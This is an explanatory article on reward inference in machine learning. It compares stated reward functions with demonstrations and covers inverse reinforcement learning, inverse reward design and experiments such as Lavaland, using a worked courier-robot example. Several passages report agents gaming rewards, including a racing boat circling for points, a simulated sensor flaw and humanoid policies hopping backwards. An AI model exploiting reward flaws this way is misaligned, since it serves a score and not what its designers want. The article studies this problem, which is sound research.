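# Demonstrations that contradict the stated goal as evidence that the goal is wrong

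## Stated goals, demonstrations and the reward behind both

Reward inference is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person wants a machine to do from what the person says and does. The methods represent a goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a machine can pursue the goal by seeking outcomes with high numbers. A person can write down a reward function, called the stated reward here and a proxy reward in many papers. A person can also give a demonstration by carrying out the task while the machine records the sequence of states and actions. Either the stated reward or the demonstration can misrepresent the true reward, the unobserved function that captures what the person wants. The two sometimes conflict, and an engineer then has to decide whether the demonstration should change the goal or the machine should discount the demonstration.

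Stated rewards go wrong mostly because trade-offs are hard to put into numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not think they could write a reward for driving well. They noted that engineers adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right. It may look right only in the cases they tried. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe a racing boat in a video game that circled on the spot collecting points instead of winning the race.

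### Decision processes and linear rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task that unfolds in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also needs either a finite number of steps or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected total reward.

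Most of the work on conflicting goals assumes that the reward is linear in features. For a trajectory ξ,

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) lists how much of each measured feature the trajectory accumulates and w holds one weight per feature. The averages of φ under a policy are its feature expectations, and the weights turn them directly into the policy's expected reward. The price is that no choice of weights can penalise something that φ does not measure. Abbeel and Ng showed that the damage is bounded in their setting: if the true reward departs slightly from a linear one, the learned policy falls short of the expert's by an amount in proportion to the departure.

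In a constructed example, a courier robot must deliver a parcel and has two routes. Route A takes 2 minutes and crosses a lawn. Route B takes 5 minutes and avoids the lawn. Two features describe a trip: the minutes it takes and whether it crosses the lawn (1 or 0). The stated reward is minus the minutes, so its weights are −1 and 0. Another candidate for the true reward also subtracts 6 for crossing the lawn, so its weights are −1 and −6.

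| Route | Minutes | Lawn crossed | Stated reward (time only) | Rival reward (time and lawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The person states "time only" and then demonstrates route B. Route A scores 3 points higher than B under the stated reward and 3 points lower under the rival. A robot that flipped a fair coin between the routes would have feature expectations of 3.5 minutes and 0.5 lawn crossings, which are worth −3.5 under the stated reward and −6.5 under the rival. Real problems have many more than two candidate rewards, often a continuum of weights, but the reasoning is the same.

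### Behaviour as evidence

Bayes' rule connects what the person did to what the person wants:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward and c is the person's signal, such as a demonstration. P(r) is the prior, the candidate's probability before the signal is seen. P(c | r) is the observation model, or likelihood, which is the assumed probability that a person with reward r would give signal c. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities of all candidates sum to 1 gives the posterior. A candidate gains probability when the signal is more likely under it than under its rivals.

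Everything then depends on the observation model, and the standard one is Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set C, which contains the options the person is assumed to have chosen from. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by one point of reward, the person picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and about 95% of the time at β = 3. Because β multiplies the reward, its value depends on the reward's units. If the courier's time is measured in seconds instead of minutes, every gap in reward grows sixtyfold, so β has to be sixty times smaller to describe the same person.

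Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this formula also covers comparisons, physical corrections, switching a robot off and writing a reward, provided that a grounding function maps each signal to the robot behaviour it stands for. A demonstration is already behaviour, so it stands for itself. Its choice set is every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes this set, so the machine may assume the wrong one. They also derive the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of a person who settles for a choice within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. As β grows without limit, the formula becomes a constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as every alternative. If the courier loses one point per minute, a perfectly rational choice of route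 B implies a lawn penalty of at least 3 points.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations in a decision process with an unknown reward to find a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or close to it. Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of returning a single one.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods that assume the expert behaves optimally. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed the expert to make mistakes. They applied the exponential formula to single actions, scoring each by the total reward that follows if the expert acts optimally afterwards, with a confidence parameter in place of β. They still assumed that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, is not exploring, and follows one fixed policy.

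They had good reason to want a distribution, because behaviour seldom singles out one reward. In their four-state example, at least three sensible rewards explain the same policy. Route B on its own is just as ambiguous. It fits a lawn penalty of 6 or 60, a person who enjoys long trips, and a reward of zero for everything, which makes every route optimal. The stated reward is useful partly because it rules some of these out, since "time only" gives little reason to think the person enjoys long trips.

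### When a demonstration contradicts a goal

A demonstration contradicts a stated reward when the stated reward of another available trajectory is much higher than that of the demonstrated one. The gap is the stated reward of the best available trajectory minus that of the demonstrated one. Under the Boltzmann formula, if the stated reward were the true one, the person would be exp(β × gap) times as likely to take the best trajectory as the one they took. The courier's gap is 3, so this factor is about 20 at β = 1 but only about 1.35 at β = 0.1.

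So "well above" has no meaning without an assumption about how careful the person is. The same three-minute gap contradicts the stated goal if the demonstrator is careful, but is almost no evidence against it if they are erratic. Which routes count as "available" matters just as much. If builders had fenced off the lawn that morning, route A would not have been an option and there would be no gap.

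Many demonstrations add information without contradicting the stated goal. Suppose a third route took 2 minutes and avoided the lawn. The stated reward doesn't account for lawns, so it ties this route with route A. A person who demonstrates the third route has shown something about lawns without breaking any instruction.

### What may have gone wrong

The simplest explanation of a real contradiction between a demonstration and the stated reward is that the reward is missing something. The person cares about the lawn but left it out of the reward, perhaps because there was no lawn on the street where she first tried the robot.

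The stated goal may also be right and the demonstration flawed. The person may have taken a wrong turn, followed a habit, or been pushing a cart that would have sunk into the grass. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, note that people underemphasise some features when they demonstrate, because of mental load or because the motion is physically hard. Such errors need not cancel out over many demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, including loss aversion, forgetfulness and short planning horizons. A model that expects only random noise will infer a preference from a repeated mistake, so it would treat ten habitual trips along route B as very strong evidence of the person's preferences about lawns.

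That last case is partly a fault in the machine's model of the person, and such a fault can produce a contradiction by itself. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly wrapped pack of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper and larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes bright wrapping and paying more. They tested the idea in small grid worlds with simulated people. In one, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal square, while the robot assumed that the person could also choose a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person therefore gave a long path that touched lava. The robot treated this as a deliberate choice, and its policy ended up 0.666 points of true reward worse than it would have been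 with the right choice set. In the extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. In the randomised runs, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, so a wrong choice set often did no harm, and a few very bad cases drove the averages.

Other parts of the model can fail too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the three usual models of the demonstrator (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a related maximum-entropy model) are all simpler than real people, and therefore wrong to some degree. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows mathematically that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

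A conflict between the stated goal and the demonstrations at least proves that something is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, or she may mean it and give in to cake. If one method infers with high confidence from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers with high confidence from her behavior that she prefers cake, at least one of them is confidently wrong.

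More demonstrations will not necessarily show whether the stated goal is wrong or the person is planning badly. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Someone who takes the slower Route B, which avoids the lawn, could be a good planner who cares about the lawn, a hopeless planner who wants speed, or an excellent planner who wants to be late. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are at least as simple as the sensible one. Inferring the reward therefore requires an assumption about how people plan that does not come from the observations. A stated reward is extra evidence that their setting does not include, but interpreting it also requires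 a model of how people write goals.

### Keeping the goal and dropping the demonstration

Much practical work in robot learning holds the goal fixed, so this question doesn't arise. It usually starts from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, and uses the goal to judge the quality of the examples. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to rank the demonstrations by total reward, keep the top k per cent, and clone those. A softer version keeps all the demonstrations and gives better-scoring actions more weight.

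*Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a paper on models that reason over images and text, applies the strictest form of the rule. It uses an expert's chain of reasoning in training only if the final answer is correct, on the ground that a failed chain contradicts the reward and destabilises learning.

Other methods compare the demonstrator's actions with the learner's. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses a "Q-filter", in which a critic network estimates the total reward each action will lead to, and the learner stops imitating wherever its own action scores higher than the demonstrator's. The filter sped up learning, though results on longer tasks were mixed. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance ε, so that imitation stops only when the learner's action scores higher by more than a set fraction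 of that action's estimated value. This margin is close to the "well above" in the definition of a contradiction. For a courier robot that already prefers route A, the values are −2 for route A and −5 for route B, so ε would have to exceed 1.5 before the demonstration of route B had any influence.

Recent robotics papers score demonstrations with learned measures of success or progress instead of a written reward. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) discards a demonstration when a classifier's average predicted chance of success falls below a threshold. *SARM* (2025) instead gives each short segment a weight between 0 and 1 based on the progress it makes. *WARP-RM* (2026) explains that weighting segments helps because an episode can contain both good stretches and fumbles, which would otherwise be kept or discarded together. As the data included more inefficient demonstrations,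 plain cloning fell to 2 successes in 20 attempts at folding a crumpled T-shirt, while the weighted version succeeded 19 times.

That is a big, credible improvement, but everyone agrees on what a folded T-shirt is. The result shows that filtering works when the score is right and the demonstrations are clumsy. It is not evidence that filtering works when the score leaves something out. Filtering assumes that the score ranks the demonstrations as the person would, and that a demonstration can teach the machine how to reach the goal but not what the goal is.

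Suppose the courier has ten demonstrations, eight along route B and two along route A, and we keep the top 20 per cent by stated reward. Only the two that cross the lawn remain. The filter has removed all evidence that the person minds people crossing the lawn, so the remaining data agree perfectly with "time only". In Bayesian terms, filtering by the stated reward amounts to giving that reward a prior probability of 1, which no number of detours round the lawn can lower. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives up that certainty and treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants.

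## Treating a written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

A reward that engineers have tuned by hand is good evidence about what they want in the situations they tried, but poor evidence about what they want in other situations. Inverse reward design formalizes this idea. The robot infers which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write the reward she did, given the environment in which she wrote and tested it.

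Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the idea with the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot travels to a target across grass and dirt. Alice rewards fast arrival and penalises grass. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives into it. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map Alice tried, so her choice of one reward is no evidence against the other.

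### The designer's problem, run backwards

Inverse reward design builds on the reward design problem, in which a designer has a true reward that she cannot write out in full. She has a set of rewards that she could write and a world model, which is a Markov decision process without a reward. She also has an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot follows each trajectory when given a particular reward. She tries to pick the reward that makes the robot do best by her true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot knows which reward she picked and has to infer the true one.

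That requires an observation model, and the method's central assumption supplies it. A designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the design environment scores well under her true reward. Let v be the weights of the stated reward and w the weights of a candidate for the true reward. Let Φ(v) be the feature expectations of a robot that follows v in the design environment. The true reward that the robot can expect to collect is then w · Φ(v), and the likelihood is

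P(v | w) = exp(β · w · Φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β · w · Φ(u)) du

The integral runs over every reward u that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule, with a prior P(w), then gives the posterior.

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with written rewards as the choice set. The coefficient β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards rather than at performing the task. The weights v affect the likelihood only through Φ(v), so two stated rewards that produce the same behaviour in the design environment provide the same evidence about the true reward, even if their weights differ.

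The courier example shows how much the design environment matters. Suppose the robot's owner can write one of two rewards, "time only" or "time and lawn" (which subtracts 6 for crossing the lawn). Suppose also that β is 1 and that the robot always takes the best route under the reward it has. The owner writes "time only".

If the owner wrote the reward for the street with the lawn, "time only" would send the robot along route A and "time and lawn" would send it along route B. An owner who wants only speed gets −2 from route A and −5 from route B, so she writes "time only" about 95% of the time. An owner who minds the lawn gets −8 from route A and −5 from route B, so she writes "time only" about 5% of the time. On a street with no lawn, both rewards send the robot the same way, so each owner is equally likely to write either one.

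| Design environment | Chance of writing "time only" if she wants only speed | Chance if she also minds the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Street with the lawn | 95% | 5% |
| Street without a lawn | 50% | 50% |

A robot that starts with even odds on the two candidates ends up 95% confident in "time only" in the first case and learns nothing about lawns in the second.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way listeners interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, an owner who left out the lawn had an easy chance to mention it if the street had a lawn, but no reason to if it didn't.

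### Two ways round the normalising constant

The robot has to include Z(w) because it differs between candidates. Without it, a candidate that gives high reward to every possible behaviour would seem to explain any stated reward very well. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this by comparing the behaviour that v produces with the behaviour the designer could have got by writing a different reward.

Z(w) is very hard to compute. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many alternatives u, and finding Φ(u) for each one requires solving a planning problem.

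The first approximation is to sample. The robot draws a limited number of alternative rewards u₁, u₂ and so on, solves the planning problem for each, and replaces the integral with a sum:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β · w · Φ(w)) + Σ exp(β · w · Φ(uᵢ))

The first term stands for a designer who wrote down her true reward exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added it because it worked better in practice.

The second approximation replaces the alternative rewards with alternative trajectories:

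Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

The likelihood then simplifies to

P(v | w) ≈ [exp(w · Φ(v)) / ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The part in square brackets is the Boltzmann probability, with a rationality coefficient of 1, of a demonstration whose features are Φ(v). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing that demonstration β times. So the robot can plan in the design environment with the stated reward, note the features of the resulting behaviour, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A higher β means the robot trusts the designer more.

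This lets us count a stated reward as a number of real demonstrations. With β = 3, "time only" written for the street with the lawn counts as about three trips along route A. If it was written for a street without a lawn, it counts as three trips that went nowhere near grass, which give no evidence about the person's view of lawns.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot moves one square at a time. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off grass and avoiding lava. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that maximised the stated reward literally with robots that used each approximation to infer a posterior over the true reward and then planned cautiously. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava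 on the test map.

Two proof-of-concept conditions gave the robot convenient features. In one, it could sense lava directly, but the design map contained none, so the stated weight on lava meant nothing. The other imitated reward hacking, in which a machine scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Two sensors that reported the terrain always agreed on the design map. On the test map, the first read lava as grass and the second read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the second would head for the lava.

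The other two conditions were harder because no feature stood for lava. For each square, the robot observed 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the hidden terrain type. The simulated designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but did not consider that lava might exist. In one condition, the stated reward came from a linear regression on 1,000 sampled squares of dirt, grass and target. In the other, a classifier labelled every square as one of those three types, and the reward applied to the labels.

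The inferring robots entered lava less often than the literal one in both proof-of-concept conditions, and the results were similar with the regression. With the regression, many ways of weighting the 50 numbers fit the three familiar terrains about equally well, and some of them penalise lava heavily, so a cautious robot avoids lava without having any concept of it. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because a classifier with three labels has to give lava one of them, and sometimes it labelled lava as the target.

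This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but only in a toy world where a program played the designer. The planning rule was also chosen after a preliminary comparison on the two proof-of-concept set-ups, which probably inflates those results a little. Touching lava is a one-sided measure, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

### Planning against the worst plausible reward

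A posterior over rewards is only useful if the robot accounts for the uncertainty when it plans. Maximising expected reward doesn't do this. When rewards are linear, it is the same as planning with the average weights, so the spread around the average has no effect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. Suppose the courier's owner wrote "time only" for a street without a lawn, and the sampled lawn weights are −6, 0 and +6. The average lawn weight is 0, so the expected-reward planner takes route A for a score of −2. In the worst case route A scores −8 and route B scores −5, so the cautious planner takes route B.

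The robot can look for the worst case once per trajectory or separately at every step. Looking at every step is more pessimistic, because a different reward can be the worst one each time, and it was considerably more reliable in Lavaland. A sample of weights may well include one set that gives lava a low reward and another that gives something else a low reward, but it is less likely to include one set that does this for everything.

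Unlike expected-reward planning, worst-case planning can reach a different decision when only the zero point of the reward changes. Suppose an engineer records whether the courier avoided the lawn (1 or 0) instead of whether it crossed the lawn, and flips the sign of the three sampled weights to match. Each sampled reward still ranks the routes as before. But route A now scores −2 under all three samples, while route B scores −11 in the worst case, so the cautious robot switches to driving over the grass.

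The remedy is to measure every reward against a reference point. "Inverse Reward Design" tests three: the starting state, the average features of the robot's behaviour in the design environment, and a term that reflects how much reward was available overall. The second worked best, which the paper attributes to the design and test maps being so alike. With that reference point, the courier takes route B whichever way the lawn is recorded.

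A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would love. "Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a giant pot of gold. If the new feature on the courier's street were a covered arcade that the owner would be delighted to see the robot use, the calculation would be the same and the robot would still take the five-minute route. A demonstration of a trip through the arcade is evidence that could change this.

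The same trade-off appears when the posterior comes from demonstrations alone. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grid world in which one square had an unknown reward. Under the average reward, the route through that square was worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the learner took the direct route. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the direct route's value to 2.7, so the learner took the detour.

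### Limits of the method

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name several limits of their approach. Inference requires solving planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. The method uses linear rewards, and it cannot work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot in Lavaland saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward would score lava correctly.

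The last limit is that the likelihood assumes a designer's errors are independent and random, so it does not account for mistakes she makes systematically. "Inverse Reward Design" leaves studies of real designers to later work.

### How people actually write rewards

Studies support the idea that designers tune a reward until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described how they arrived at their rewards. All eight started with a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the learned driving was satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

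Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small grid world. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward was supposed to work whichever corners held the food and water.

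Among these participants, 83% wrote a reward that produced the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote one that still did so when the food and water were in opposite corners. Inverse reward design predicts this pattern, and Booth and colleagues say that it supports the method. The result is striking because the reward had only four numbers and the grid was tiny, though it comes from a single task.

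The same study, however, casts doubt on the assumption that errors are random. Most participants (83%) set their numbers by ranking how good it was to be in each state. Learning algorithms add up rewards over time, so a modest reward for a mediocre state can add up to more than the reward for the goal if the agent can keep collecting it. Only 30% of participants said anything that showed they were thinking about this accumulation. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. As with a habitual mistake in demonstrations, a robot that expects only random errors would take this reward as weak but real evidence that the participant wanted it to keep drinking.

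The agent model may also differ from the learning algorithm the designer used to test her reward. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a different reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. In separate simulations, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The two rankings were at best weakly related. So a designer who tests her reward with one learning algorithm is reacting to the behaviour that algorithm produces. If the robot computes Φ(v) by assuming a near-perfect planner, it may conclude that she approved behaviour she never saw.

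Almost all participants (97%) added rewards for intermediate steps, such as drinking, although the learning algorithms did not need them. A robot that took these rewards literally would conclude that the designer values drinking for its own sake. Inverse reward design considers only the behaviour the rewards produce, which is a better guide to what such a designer meant.

Tests of the inverse reward design likelihood from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Much recent work instead automates the trial and error of reward design, using language models to write a reward, train a policy on it and revise it based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. Two of its authors watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each one did the task and whether it did so naturally. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained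 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

To check that training was not at fault, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. These earned a similar reward on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot. The sample is small and the raters were not independent, but it is hard to argue that hopping backwards is walking. Inverse reward design assumes that a written reward favours good behaviour in the environment it was written for. That assumption fails here, because very bad behaviour earns a high reward in that environment. A robot that applied inverse reward design to this benchmark's reward would become more confident that its designers wanted hopping.

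Not every formal account connects the stated reward to a design environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the stated reward as a random approximation that, once the true reward is fixed, does not depend on the environment. This simplifies proofs, but it removes the information a robot could use to judge which parts of the reward to trust.

### One reward per environment

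If a stated reward is evidence about one environment, a designer can supply several rewards, one for each environment, and leave the robot to combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, proposed exactly this. Ordinarily a designer looks for a single reward that works everywhere, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In their version she writes rewards v₁ to v_N for environments M₁ to M_N, and the robot multiplies the likelihoods:

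P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N)

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid if the designer wrote each reward from scratch, guided only by the true reward and the environment it was for. If she copied the first reward into the second environment and made small changes, a mistake in the first would count twice.

Written rewards can be evidence about the same goal even if they conflict when read literally. Suppose the courier's owner writes "time only" for a street without a lawn, and subtracts 10 for crossing the lawn on the street that has one. The first reward gives no evidence about lawns, and the second makes a penalty above 3 likely, so both are consistent with a single goal.

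Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online, 30 on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Writing one reward per environment took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost by not behaving optimally) in new environments. On the grid world, the average rating for speed and ease rose from 2.35 to 5.49.

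The grid-world study also comes close to directly testing inverse reward design with human designers. Ratner and colleagues took the single rewards that participants had written for all the environments together, treated each one as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself, and planned with the average of the resulting posterior. Regret fell even without cautious planning, though it stayed higher than with separate rewards.

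However, the experimenters showed participants a desired trajectory and asked them for a reward that would produce it. This guaranteed that participants were aiming at good behaviour in the design environment, so the experiment did not test the assumption that most needs testing. Real designers also have to decide what good behaviour is, which the paper acknowledges its participants did not have to do.

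In follow-up experiments, Ratner and colleagues found that a written reward is most informative when few rewards would produce the desired trajectory in that environment. People took longer to find a suitable reward in these environments, but it generalised better, with lower regret in new environments. The courier's two streets fit this pattern. On the street without a lawn, every lawn weight produces the right route, so a reward written there is easy to get right but gives the robot no information about lawns. On the other street, only lawn penalties below 3 lead to route A.

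### Demonstrations outside the design environment

A demonstration can therefore contradict the literal wording of a stated reward without contradicting the evidence that the reward provides. Suppose the owner writes "time only" on the street without a lawn and later demonstrates route B on the street with a lawn. The gap is 3 points, as before, but the stated reward left the two candidates at even odds, so it provides no evidence against the demonstration. With β = 1 for the demonstration as well, the probability of "time and lawn" rises to about 95%.

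If she had written "time only" for the street with the lawn, her stated reward and her demonstration would really conflict. The stated reward would favour "time only" by about 20 to 1 and the demonstration would favour "time and lawn" by about 20 to 1, so the robot would be back at even odds.

Whether one lawn penalty can explain both a written reward and a demonstration depends on the trade-offs they imply, not on where the demonstration takes place. Suppose the owner wrote "time only" for the street with the lawn and was happy for the robot to take route A. If she was careful, her lawn penalty is below 3 points. Now suppose that on a different street she walks one minute further to keep off the grass. The stated reward is still wrong about that trip, but a penalty of 2 explains both of her choices. If she walks ten minutes further, no lawn penalty explains both, so either the reward or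 the demonstration has to be discounted, even though she has never been on that street before.

Inverse reward design depends on the robot knowing what the design environment was, and people rarely record it. The paper on driving rewards reviewed ten publications, and only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending a run and the length of a time step. Designers also may not know which situations their tests have missed. In simulations reported in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), one situation that exposed a flawed driving reward was an almost empty road with two other cars, where the car using that reward crashed. A standard measure of difficulty had rated situations like this as easy.

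A robot that guesses the design environment wrongly can trust the stated goal too much or too little. If it assumes that the courier's owner had lawns in mind when she did not, it will treat her silence about them as a preference and count that as evidence against her demonstration. If it assumes that she had never considered lawns when she had, one careless detour will be enough to make it reject a goal she meant.

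## Weighing a stated reward and a demonstration together

A robot that has both a written reward and a demonstration has to compare a formula with a behavior, such as a walk down a street. Jeon and colleagues make the two comparable by treating both as choices that a person made because she expected a good result. In their framework, reward-rational implicit choice, an engineer specifies a choice set and a grounding function for each kind of signal. A choice is "implicit" when nobody laid out the options for the person.

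For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the choice set has two options. The grounding function maps "do nothing" to the trajectory the robot was about to follow, and "off" to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that standing still has a higher true reward than carrying on, and the robot can use that evidence in other situations too.

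### The two signals side by side

| | Demonstration | Stated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choice set | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Every reward she could have written |
| Grounding function | The trajectory stands for itself | The reward stands for the robot's behaviour when it follows that reward in the design environment |
| What β measures | How reliably she performs the task (β_d) | How reliably she writes rewards (β_p, with p for proxy) |
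| Likelihood is proportional to | exp(β_d × true reward of the trajectory) | exp(β_p × expected true reward of that behaviour) |

The stated-reward column is the inverse reward design likelihood, rewritten as a choice. Both columns score behaviour by the same true reward, so both exponents are measured in points of true reward and β_d can be compared with β_p.

The demonstration column can be hard to apply. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the choice set is very large and may be infinite. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out that when chance affects what happens, a person can't pick a whole trajectory in advance, because she has to react to events as they occur. They therefore treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time. *Multi-Modal,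 Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does the same within Jeon and colleagues' framework. The courier has only two routes and always completes the one it starts, so neither problem arises in that example.

### Multiplying the evidence

The robot can multiply likelihoods across different kinds of signal, as Ratner and colleagues did for several written rewards. This is valid if each signal is independent of the others once we fix the true reward, which statisticians call conditional independence:

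P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each factor is a Boltzmann formula with its own choice set, grounding function and β. The order of the signals doesn't matter, so a robot can treat the posterior from the written reward as its prior when it sees the demonstration.

In the courier example, "time only" and "time and lawn" start with even odds, and they are also the only two rewards the owner could have written. She writes "time only" and then demonstrates route B n times on the street with the lawn.

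If she wrote the reward for a street without a lawn, only the demonstrations are evidence about whether she cares about the lawn. A single demonstration with β_d = 1 then gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of "time and lawn".

If she wrote it for the street with the lawn and both routes open, the odds in favour of "time and lawn" are

exp(3 × (n × β_d − β_p))

This formula comes from counting the mistakes the owner must have made under each candidate. If she only wants speed, her written reward was right and each trip along route B was a 3-point mistake. If she cares about the lawn, all her trips were right, and writing "time only" was a 3-point mistake because it sends the robot along route A. A 3-point mistake is exp(3β) times less likely than the right choice, so the robot favours the candidate that requires the more likely set of mistakes.

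One written reward and one demonstration cancel out when their β values are equal, as before. Now suppose the robot trusts her written rewards more than her demonstrations, with β_p = 3 and β_d = 1.

| Trips along route B | Odds, "time and lawn" to "time only" | Probability of "time and lawn" | Same, if she wrote the reward for a street without a lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8,103 | 0.01% | 50% |
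| 1 | 1 to 403 | 0.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 to 20 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 3 | even | 50% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 20 to 1 | 95% | over 99.99% |

Three demonstrations tie with the stated reward, and a fourth overturns it. The robot's probability that the stated reward is wrong rises from 5% after two demonstrations to 95% after four. The number of demonstrations needed for a tie is β_p/β_d, so doubling β_p, the trust in written rewards, would double that number.

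The cancellation also depends on which candidates the robot considers. Route B takes 3 minutes longer, so an owner with a lawn penalty of exactly 3 doesn't care which route the robot takes. The two mistakes are the same size because the rival penalty of 6 is 3 points above that and "time only" is 3 points below it. If the rival penalty were 60, writing "time only" for that street would have been a 57-point mistake. At β = 1 for both signals, it would take 19 trips along route B to outweigh the stated reward. Each trip adds a factor of at most about 21, however large the penalty, because it shows only that she preferred route B to route A.

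If the robot considers every possible lawn penalty, with one signal of each kind and β = 1 for both, a penalty of 3 fits best. It fits about 5.5 times as well as either 0 or 6, and under it neither signal was a mistake. The conflict that left two candidates tied now leads to a compromise. That compromise is reasonable if the owner mildly dislikes crossing the lawn, but wrong if she has a strong view and one of her signals was a slip.

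### When the signals share a cause

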